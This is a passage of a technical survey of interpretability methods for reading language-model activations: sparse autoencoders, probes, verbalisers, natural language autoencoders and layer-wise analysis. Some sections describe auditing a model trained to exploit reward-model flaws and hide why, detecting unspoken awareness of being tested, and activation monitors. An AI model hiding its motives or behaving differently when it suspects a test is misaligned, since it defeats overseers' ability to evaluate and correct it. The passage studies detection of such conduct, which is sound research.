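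The paper's main result, that random baselines match trained SAEs, comes mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction it needs to learn, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully random versions did clearly worse at rebuilding states and changing facts.

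The result for detecting concepts is more damaging, because a dictionary with random decoder directions did as well as a trained one. This is probably because almost any concept will match some of the random dictionary's 73,728 latents by chance. Finding one latent that detects a concept is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has isolated it.

### Comparisons with probes and simple baselines

If latents correspond to the model's features, they should be useful inputs for a classifier. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they chose the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the state.

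An SAE computes its latents from the state, so they can't contain information that the state lacks. They could still help by making the relevant information easier to find in a small or noisy dataset. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the probing method that did best on validation data for each task, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and compared the results on test data. With plenty of training data, they picked SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including the SAE option made average test performance slightly worse. It brought no meaningful gain with few examples or unbalanced classes either. In direct comparisons, an SAE probe was no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

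An earlier report had found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by taking each latent's highest value over all tokens, which raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed standard probes from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when the standard probes also combined information from all tokens. Much of the advantage therefore came from a weak baseline.

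Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Partly for this reason, their team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

In *AxBench* (2025), simple baselines did better than SAEs at steering a model to bring a chosen concept into its answers. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute this. They used labelled examples to choose and describe the SAE latents, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Poor selection of latents therefore explains some of the SAEs' weak results, but the improvement depends on labels, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

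### Discovery instead of detection

*Position* (2025) argues that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong tasks. Detection and steering both start from a concept that the researcher already has. SAEs could instead be used to discover new concepts in data, which a probe can't do because it needs labels first. For example, an auditor might use an SAE to look for an unsuspected source of bias, or a medical researcher might use one to look for an unknown predictor of disease.

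Kantamneni and colleagues' own results give this some support. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they found a latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. A standard probe could have revealed the same flaw, since it was also most active on punctuation when they ran it over other text. But they ran that check only after they had found the flaw through the latent. They also note that a probe finds only one broad direction, whereas an SAE can separate several independent ones.

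This suggests reading a token by using an SAE to propose features and other methods to test them. A surprising feature label is a reason to collect examples, train a probe on them, and intervene on the residual stream.

### Days of the week

An SAE finding casts doubt on the assumption that each feature has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents whose decoder directions had high cosine similarity, then rebuilt states from one group at a time. In the GPT-2 states rebuilt from one group, the days of the week lay in order around a circle. Other groups produced the same pattern for months and for years of the twentieth century.

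A circle needs two dimensions. If n is the number of days after Monday, each day lies at

(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62, so a reading along that direction gives the same value for both. Any other single direction also loses part of the arrangement. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds.

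They then tested whether models use the circle to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the state at the day's name to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds days or months using ordinary addition rather than by moving that many steps around the circle. To find the month six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the state into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer "14". Both results can be true, since the circle at "August" can supply the starting month without being where the model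 does the sum.

The points between the days may not mean anything either. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved states steadily around the circle at an early layer of the same model. The output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Adding a time of day to the prompt shifted the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours.

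If the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, the example is less of a problem for SAEs than it first appeared. A dictionary with one latent per day can identify the right day. It loses only the order of the days, which we can recover from the angles between the latents' directions.

### Line length

A character count can take many more values than a day of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although it receives tokens instead of characters. They found that the model represents the count along a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. The SAE covers this curve with a family of latents, each active over its own range of counts. The researchers compare these latents to place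 cells, neurons in an animal's brain that respond to particular locations.

To read the count, one has to combine neighbouring latents. Suppose one latent peaks at 40 characters and another at 50, and their strengths are 3 and 1. A weighted average gives

(3 × 40 + 1 × 50) / 4 = 42.5

though neither latent's label would mention 42. The labels may not mention counting at all. In a follow-up on open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found latents whose strength rose and fell with position in the line, but their automatic labels often missed this role.

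Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that curved features could explain several of the problems with SAEs. A curve can be divided among latents in many equally good ways, so different seeds would produce different divisions. Steering with a single latent would push the state off the curve. In the counting example, adding more of the latent for 50 leaves the latent for 40 active, and the result may not match the state for any count.

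This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial features that were all single directions, and three of the four SAE designs still missed most of them.

An SAE could represent a curve with a small, fixed group of latents that are all active together, or with many latents that each cover a short stretch. Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs use a muddled mixture of both. The researchers recover curves by searching for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They consider this the best available method but an unreliable one, because many latents respond to a mixture of values.

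## Having a language model describe a state in words

A verbaliser is a language model that takes a state as input and describes it in words. Its readout can express how concepts relate, which a list of tokens can't. But a language model can write a plausible sentence about almost anything, so researchers have to find out how much of the sentence comes from the state.

### Copying a state into another prompt

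Two methods from 2024, Patchscopes (by Ghandeharioun and colleagues) and SelfIE (by Chen, Vondrick and Mao), use an ordinary language model without further training. The researcher runs the model on a text and copies the state at one token. A second prompt contains a placeholder. The researcher puts the copied state there and lets the model continue. To read the state at the end of "United States", the second prompt could be

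The currency of x is

where x is the placeholder. If the model continues with "the dollar", it has presumably got the country from the copied state, since the second prompt doesn't name one. It may also have guessed, because the dollar is a likely answer for any country.

The source layer, where the state comes from, determines what information the state contains. The earliest layers may not yet have added what the model learned about a name in training. The target layer, where the state goes in, determines what the model can do with it. Early layers normally receive something close to a token embedding, so they may misprocess a state from the middle of the network. Late layers normally receive states more like it, but few layers then remain in which attention can carry the information to the end of the prompt. Putting the state into the last layer and reading the prediction at the same position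 gives the logit lens.

The best target layer is hard to know in advance, so researchers usually try them all and count a success if any answer is right. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes named the right currency for 31 per cent of countries and the right sport for 73 per cent of athletes, averaged over source layers 1 to 15. With layer 15 as the source and only the first layer as the target, the figures fell to 11 and 16 per cent. Some of the drop comes from having one guess instead of 32, which matters when there are only a few popular sports.

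### Training a verbaliser to answer questions

LatentQA, introduced by Pan and colleagues in 2024, trains a copy of the model to answer questions about the original's states. Each training conversation follows an instruction that gives the assistant a personality or constraint, so the researchers know what the assistant's states should represent. They insert these states into the copy, ask a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and train the copy to give the known answer, such as "Formal and professional". In some examples they insert only states from the user's message and the reply, so the copy has to infer the instruction from its effects.

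Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two other kinds of training data. One consists of yes-or-no questions made from seven classification datasets, such as whether a statement is true. The other asks the verbaliser to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones whose states it receives, so any text can serve as training data. The full set had about a million examples, and training on it took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B. A prompt with two states might read

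Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

where the first two question marks are placeholders. After the verbaliser's second layer, the method adds the inserted state v to the state h that is already at the placeholder:

h' = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This gives v the same length as h, whichever layer v came from, so the verbaliser receives the direction of v but not its original length.

Karvonen and colleagues tested these verbalisers, which they call Activation Oracles, on models with secrets that don't appear in the prompt. One test used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Asking the oracle a single question revealed the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions written in base64, and the oracle identified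 them 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind. Over four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used the model's internals, though prompting the model worked better on one of them.

The oracles often give wrong answers. Their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty, so they answer even when the state contains little relevant information.

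### Does the verbaliser need the state?

A reader who sees the words "United States" can name the country's currency without looking inside a model. Li and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 8B the original text instead of the states and asked it six sets of such questions. It answered 64 per cent correctly, the same as a LatentQA verbaliser that had the states, while Patchscopes answered 38 per cent correctly. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did best, at 68 per cent, compared with 61 per cent for LatentQA and 27 per cent for Patchscopes.

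A verbaliser could reach these scores by recovering the text from the states and then answering from its own knowledge. To test whether the states contain enough information for this, Li and colleagues trained another model to rebuild the text from them. Given only the rebuilt text, Llama answered 82 per cent of the currency questions correctly, compared with 79 per cent for the LatentQA verbaliser. On questions about athletes' sports, Llama scored 76 per cent and the verbaliser 84 per cent.

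They then tried to separate the verbaliser's knowledge from that of the target model, which produces the states. They wrote biographies of invented people with invented favourite foods, games and so on, and varied which model learned the biographies. The table gives the average accuracy over six such attributes.

| Which model had learned the facts | LatentQA verbaliser | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
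| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

In the last row, both methods did about as well as when the target also knew the facts, whereas a verbaliser that reported only the target's knowledge would do no better than chance. Guessing explains part of these scores, since each question in the last two rows had at most ten possible answers. The states may also have held little to report, since a linear probe trained on them averaged only 0.25. The zeros come from a version with more possible answers, all invented, so the verbaliser would have had to produce names it had never seen.

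Activation Oracles did better on a similar test with real foods and games. Karvonen and colleagues taught the target model facts about 100 invented people, whose attributes were unrelated to their names. In open models, the oracle answered about 14 per cent of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 per cent. These scores are low, but the prompt contained only a name and the oracle had never learned the facts, so some of its answers must have come from the states.

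### Natural language autoencoders

Training a verbaliser to answer questions requires examples with known answers, and a question can suggest its own answer. For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked one such verbaliser, called an oracle, about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks. Its output was a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Rewording questions also changed their oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent.

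Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor answers. It consists of a verbaliser V, which writes a text z about a state h, and a reconstructor R, which tries to rebuild h from the text alone. Both start as copies of the target model, though R keeps only the layers up to the one that h comes from. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many states and the texts that V writes about them, with every state first scaled to length one.

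Untrained copies write nonsense, because V has never received a middle-layer state in place of a token embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a model would need to represent to predict the next token. For a history text that ended at "Annals of the Jos", Claude noted that the name "Joseon Dynasty" needed completing and that the text was a formal account of court politics. V learned to write these descriptions from the states, and R learned to recover the states from the descriptions.

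The main training then repeats these steps:

1. V writes several texts about the same state.
2. R rebuilds the state from each text, and the squared error gives each text a score.
3. Reinforcement learning makes V more likely to write texts like those with the smallest errors. A penalty discourages V from drifting into unreadable text.
4. R takes a gradient step towards giving the correct state for each text.

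V needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of words, which can't change by small amounts as R's numbers can.

The researchers measure quality by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average state. Always returning h̄ gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The supervised stage reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

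An NLA can reveal something that nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the NLA's texts mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

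### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The loss rewards V for descriptions that let R identify the state, whether or not those descriptions are true. Suppose there are only two states, (1, 0) for texts about Korean history and (0, 1) for recipes. V could write "mentions King Jungjong" for every history text and "mentions chocolate" for every recipe. R would learn to return the right state each time, giving an FVE of 1, even if none of the history texts mentioned the king.

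Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a general form of this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, arguing that a text can be enough to identify a state while describing it wrongly. Chalnev's results with a similar, independently developed method illustrate the difference. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's texts identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same states. Chalnev concluded that the high figure mostly confirmed that the round trip worked.

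V and R might also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, so the exact wording probably doesn't carry much hidden information. But the test doesn't detect false claims that V makes consistently. If V always described a certain state with the false claim "Mentions King Jungjong", R could still reconstruct that state from the French translation.

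The loss also depends little on details. If a property accounts for 0.1 per cent of the variance among states, leaving it out of the text lowers the FVE by at most 0.001. On average, deleting a true claim from an explanation worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges explanations claim by claim. It also compares R's scores with those of an independent reconstructor, which is less likely to have learned patterns specific to V.

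The texts can become less useful even as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. All their measures of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less informative about how the model had solved a maths problem and when the author of a passage had lived. They suggest that V dropped this information in favour of details that helped R more.

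### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain mistakes about the text the model just read. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text didn't mention. Another attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt about a rabbit and a carrot.

To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check its claims. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for their repeated themes and distrust isolated details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

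Rewarding V for accuracy helps, but it can encourage vagueness. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score V's claims against the original text. When they used these scores as a reward throughout training, V's descriptions contained fewer false claims because they were vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA's description mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the description from the NLA trained with the extra reward mentioned only a "likely university setting". Adding the reward for just the last 50 rounds made the claims more accurate with only a small increase in vagueness.

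The judge can check only claims about the text and about what comes next, so this reward covers only those. Claims about the model's own thinking don't affect the reward, even though that thinking is usually what researchers most want to know about.

### Finding a hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a model whose motive they knew. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly common to all reward models. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these, such as by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide the reason. An AI agent then investigated the target. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the target had learned that its odd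 behaviour exploited known flaws in reward models.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the target's training data, agents with the NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Those without the NLA won less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA mainly helped agents connect the behaviours with a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of behaviours they found.

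However, V began as a copy of the target, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. It could have recognised a recipe with chocolate from the state and supplied the rest from memory. But NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. They presumably started with the same memories, so the difference suggests that the state mattered too. Whether the information came from the state or from V may not matter to an auditor, because V's memories are also the target's, but it does matter to someone who wants to know what the model represented at that token.

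### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model may behave better when it represents its situation as a test than it would in ordinary use, and its output may not mention the test. Anthropic reports that on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, NLA explanations showed signs that Opus 4.6 represented the task as a test. The figure was below 1 per cent for claude.ai conversations that users had allowed to be used in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of these the model's output never mentioned a test.

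These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers count. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the whole transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 explanations did. If V wrongly mentioned a test at one token in 1,000, this rule would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, of transcripts. The low figure for claude.ai suggests that such errors are rarer than that in ordinary conversation. For coding, a closer comparison is the company's internal use of Claude Code, where the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both about designing evaluations.

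It's also unclear what some of the flagged explanations mean. One explanation that was counted as showing awareness read "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a benchmark's format without believing that anyone is testing it. V is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might also have recognised the format from the contents of the state and added the name "swebench" itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the model's suspicion should have changed. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, though several differences were within the noise. But a more realistic prompt also gives V fewer clues to guess from. They also steered the model towards or away from a direction representing being tested, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. This shows that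 V responds to the direction when researchers add it to the states, but it is weaker evidence about why V mentions tests without steering.

On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measured awareness was lower than the rate at which the model said it suspected a test. The sampled tokens had mostly missed the relevant part of a long response, and even explanations at neighbouring tokens didn't mention it. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

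### Comparing the explanation with the document

A verbaliser may reveal something that the target can't report and still be less useful than reading the document. Bazzani and Mossing compared the two on three properties that could help a model predict text but that it might not state when asked: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. They asked Qwen3-8B about each property in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or NLA explanations of states at several points in the document. Qwen did better with the explanations for almost every wording.

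This suggests that the states contain information that the model doesn't use when it answers. But part of the advantage could have come from the NLA's initial training, in which V learned from descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that may have mentioned such things more often. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, did much better than Qwen did with the explanations, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to know when a book was written.

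The explanations were worse at showing why a model behaved as it did. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to a wrong option, and tested whether the explanations revealed that the mark had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor changes to the method improved the results much. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026) tested several methods of reading states, including NLAs, and found that none predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour better than reading the transcript did. This may be because a state contains little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

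### Use by December 2026

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each state, so using it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. The J-lens and J++-lens need much less compute because each applies a single linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

Averaging the states over a stretch of text also reduces the number of explanations, but it works well only for information present throughout the stretch. Bazzani and Mossing found that averaging helped reveal that Qwen had made up a fact, since the fabrication showed at every token of the invented passage. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the word appeared mostly in explanations of the state at the start of the reply.

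Anthropic has used NLAs to examine several models before release, including Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that looking inside models has become more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may catch fewer problems. The team therefore wants to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's states directly. In May 2026, however, Anthropic considered NLAs too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and its researchers tried to confirm the explanations with independent methods before fully trusting them.

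## What the state at a token holds at each depth

Every method so far reads a single state, but a ten-token question produces 340 of them in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. Which state a researcher reads largely determines what they can find. Across the layers, the state at a name first represents a fragment of a word, then the whole name, then facts about whoever or whatever has that name, and near the last layer mostly the word the model will predict next.

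### From pieces to a word

The early layers have to join the pieces of words that the tokenizer splits. Llama 2 receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Attention moves information only forward, so the last piece is the only one that can receive information from all the others.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found where this joining happens in Llama 2 7B. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, while keeping those that typically end words at the end. A classifier labelled each state as word or nonword by its four nearest neighbours among states with known labels. At the last token, accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers, rose sharply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13 of 32. At the second-to-last token, it reached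 only 61 per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the state identifies the word. They copied the state into a second prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. When the state came from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out all the pieces correctly for 64 per cent of multi-token words. For 22.6 per cent, it failed whichever layer the state came from. They suggest that the model may have no internal entry for these words, though the second prompt may have failed to retrieve some entries that do exist.

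As the model combines a word's tokens into one representation, those tokens become harder to decode from the state at the last one. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to identify the token at a position, and the tokens just before it, from the state there. They tested the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 7B completed correctly. At the last token of an entity's name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell steeply in the early layers for both "Wars" and "Star". It didn't fall this way at "Star" or at tokens outside the name.

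Some of the information must remain after what Feucht and colleagues call "erasure", because the same model could spell out most words from a single state in the repetition test. The early layers more likely convert the pieces into a format that probes trained on ordinary text can't read.

Later work has confirmed the joining reported in those two 2024 studies and traced it to particular components. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token. To measure how well the model joined the pieces, they compared the state at the last piece with the state of the same word as a single token, near the end of the network. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "po" + "or" but only 0.48 for "err" + "or".

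They then copied one component's output from a successful run into a failed one and measured how much of the gap this closed. For pairs with the same last piece, the second layer's attention output closed 53 per cent. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", attention closed 1 per cent and the MLP in that layer closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier pieces, and the MLP combines it with the last one. Across twelve models, most of the joining happened in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers.

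When the model fails to join a word's tokens, the state can represent a word that isn't in the text. After "advance" + "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The method requires a single-token version of the word for comparison. Rare names usually have none, so the method can't show how often this happens with them.

### Facts gather at the end of a name

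Once the model has assembled a name, later layers add what it learned about that name in training. Geva and colleagues measured this in 2023 in GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers). They applied the logit lens to a state, took the 50 highest-ranked tokens, and calculated what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the subject's last token, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. It stayed much lower at the subject's first token, the token after the subject and the end of the prompt.

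The lists show that these are associations rather than checked facts. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list at layer 40 included "Marvel", "Avenger", "suit" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, it included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

To find out which components add this information, the researchers zeroed either the attention or the MLP updates at the subject's last token for ten layers in a row. Removing the early MLP updates cut the share of related tokens by about 88 per cent, while removing the attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent. Some of the rise across layers could come from the readout becoming more reliable rather than the state holding more information. That can't explain the effect of removing the MLP updates, because the researchers measured it with the same readout at the same layer.

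Some models rely less on the MLPs. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, added noise to the subject's embedding and then restored one component at a time to its original output. In GPT-2 XL and a small Llama model, restoring early MLPs noticeably raised the correct answer's probability. In a small Qwen model and a DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention did more than restoring early MLPs. However, cutting off the same attention layers in another way had little effect, so the tests partly disagree about which component writes the facts. In all these models, the last token of the subject's name remains an important place to look for those facts.

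Reading the state at an earlier token of a name is therefore a common mistake. "Space" could begin "Space Needle" or "Space Jam", so its state can't single out Seattle, the Space Needle's location. Sometimes the beginning is enough to identify the name. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model that has seen "The", "E" and "iff" may already represent the Eiffel Tower.

### The handoff

The model usually needs only one of these facts, at the last position of the prompt. Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to the subject over several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers.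 The last position therefore receives information from the rest of the prompt first and information about the subject later.

For 68 per cent of the prompts given to GPT-2, the final answer was the top-ranked word in at least one attention update to the last position. In the state at the subject, the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average. A researcher who looked only at the few dozen top-ranked words in that state could easily conclude that the model hadn't recalled the fact.

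*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) identifies the layer in Gemma 3 4B where information about a token transfers to later positions, and calls it the "handoff". The researchers asked the model for the capital of Russia and replaced the state at "Russia" with the state at "Japan" from a matching prompt. The model answered "Tokyo" when they replaced the state at layer 21 or below, and "Moscow" when they replaced it at layer 22 or above. By layer 22, information about the country had already reached later positions, so replacing the state at "Russia" no longer changed the answer.

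They also used a prompt with an unstated middle step, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The table shows the J-lens's top word at three positions.

| Layer | At "containing" | At "Dallas" | At "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Whilst | Dallas | a formatting token |
| 15 | a fragment of "municipality" | Dallas | capitol |
| 21 | Maryland | Dallas | Illinois |
| 25 | Arizona | Dallas | Texas |
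| 28 | Arizona | Texas | Dallas |
| 33 | the | a comma | Austin |

"Texas" was among the top five words at "Dallas" from layer 6, but it didn't reach first place until layer 28. Across the 25 questions about US cities that the model answered correctly, the median layer at which the city's state entered the top five was 7 with the J-lens and 22 with the logit lens. Someone who used only the logit lens would have placed the first step, from city to state, far too late.

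The "Texas" at "is" seems to matter less than the one at "Dallas". Swapping one US state for another at the city token, at layer 21, changed the answer to the new state's capital in 92 per cent of 40 pairs. Swapping the state at the last token did so in at most 8 per cent. In the Dallas example, the last-token swap made the model answer "California" instead of "Sacramento", so it changed the output without changing the step from state to capital.

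### The next word takes over

The table's column for "containing" shows that a prediction is easy to mistake for a feature of the text. "Maryland" and "Arizona" are plausible words to follow "the state containing", but they have nothing to do with Dallas, which the model hasn't read yet. "Texas" at "Dallas" in the late layers could also be a prediction, because "Dallas, Texas" is a common phrase and the model does predict a comma there. The early appearance of "Texas" and the swaps are better evidence that the model has identified the state.

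A state can also contain information about words further ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a ten-token artificial prompt to bring out the words that would follow, then copied single states from GPT-J into the end of it. They supplied the correct next token and had the model predict the one after it. With states from the best layer, the prediction matched GPT-J's original one in more than 48 per cent of cases. Guessing from the supplied token alone, using counts of word pairs, matched it in 20 per cent, so the copied state must have contributed a good deal.

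Accuracy for the word after next peaked in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next word peaked at the last layer. This suggests that the last layers are used more for predicting the next word than for planning later ones. In the prompt "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" led to mentions of a movie from about layer 6 onward and to "Back to the Future" in late layers. At the "y" of "Marty", several layers gave "McDonough", a guess at a surname that gives no information about the character in the text.

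The switch to the next word is especially clear when the model is also representing something else. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. At "ook", the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens listed "orange" over a range of layers and then "edly" in the last few, so reading only the last layers would have missed "orange".

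Comparing a readout with the model's actual prediction at the same position helps catch this mistake. If "Arizona" is also one of the most likely next words, its presence in the readout isn't evidence that the text is about Arizona. The comparison can't rule out that a word is both a prediction and a feature of the text.

### Three bands of layers

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* divides the network into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" bands according to what the J-lens returns. Its layer numbers are percentages of depth, based on 25 evenly spaced layers. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise in the sensory band, which ends at about 38 per cent. They show lasting and often abstract content in the workspace band, which ends at about 92 per cent, and then turn into the next word in the motor band.

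For each layer, they first computed how similar the lens's vector for each word was to its vector for every other word, then measured how well these similarity patterns matched between layers. The layers formed three blocks, with good matches inside each block and poor ones between blocks. Four other statistics changed at roughly the same depths as the block boundaries.

| Statistic | First third | Middle band | Last layers |
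|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly rising | Jumps steeply |
| How strongly the scores single out a few words (excess kurtosis) | Near zero | High | Falls |
| How often nearby positions share a top word | Near chance | Highest | Falls towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the word vectors span | Small | Large | Larger still |

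The third row shows why the middle band is the best place to look for a topic or an unspoken step. A top word that persists across neighbouring tokens is unlikely to be just the current token or the next one. The boundaries are less exact than the percentages suggest. Sampling only 25 layers makes the changes look sharper than they are, and in some models the changes are more gradual, so a researcher should locate the boundaries again for each model.

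### Halfway between two countries

All these statistics come from the J-lens, so the boundary at 38 per cent might reflect the lens rather than the model. The researchers therefore tested it with a measurement that doesn't use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

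At α = 0 the input is country B, and at α = 1 it is country A. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, which makes 640 combinations, and varied α from 0 to 1 in each. At every layer, they measured how far the state had moved from its value for B towards its value for A:

share = (h(α) − h(0)) · (h(1) − h(0)) / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖²

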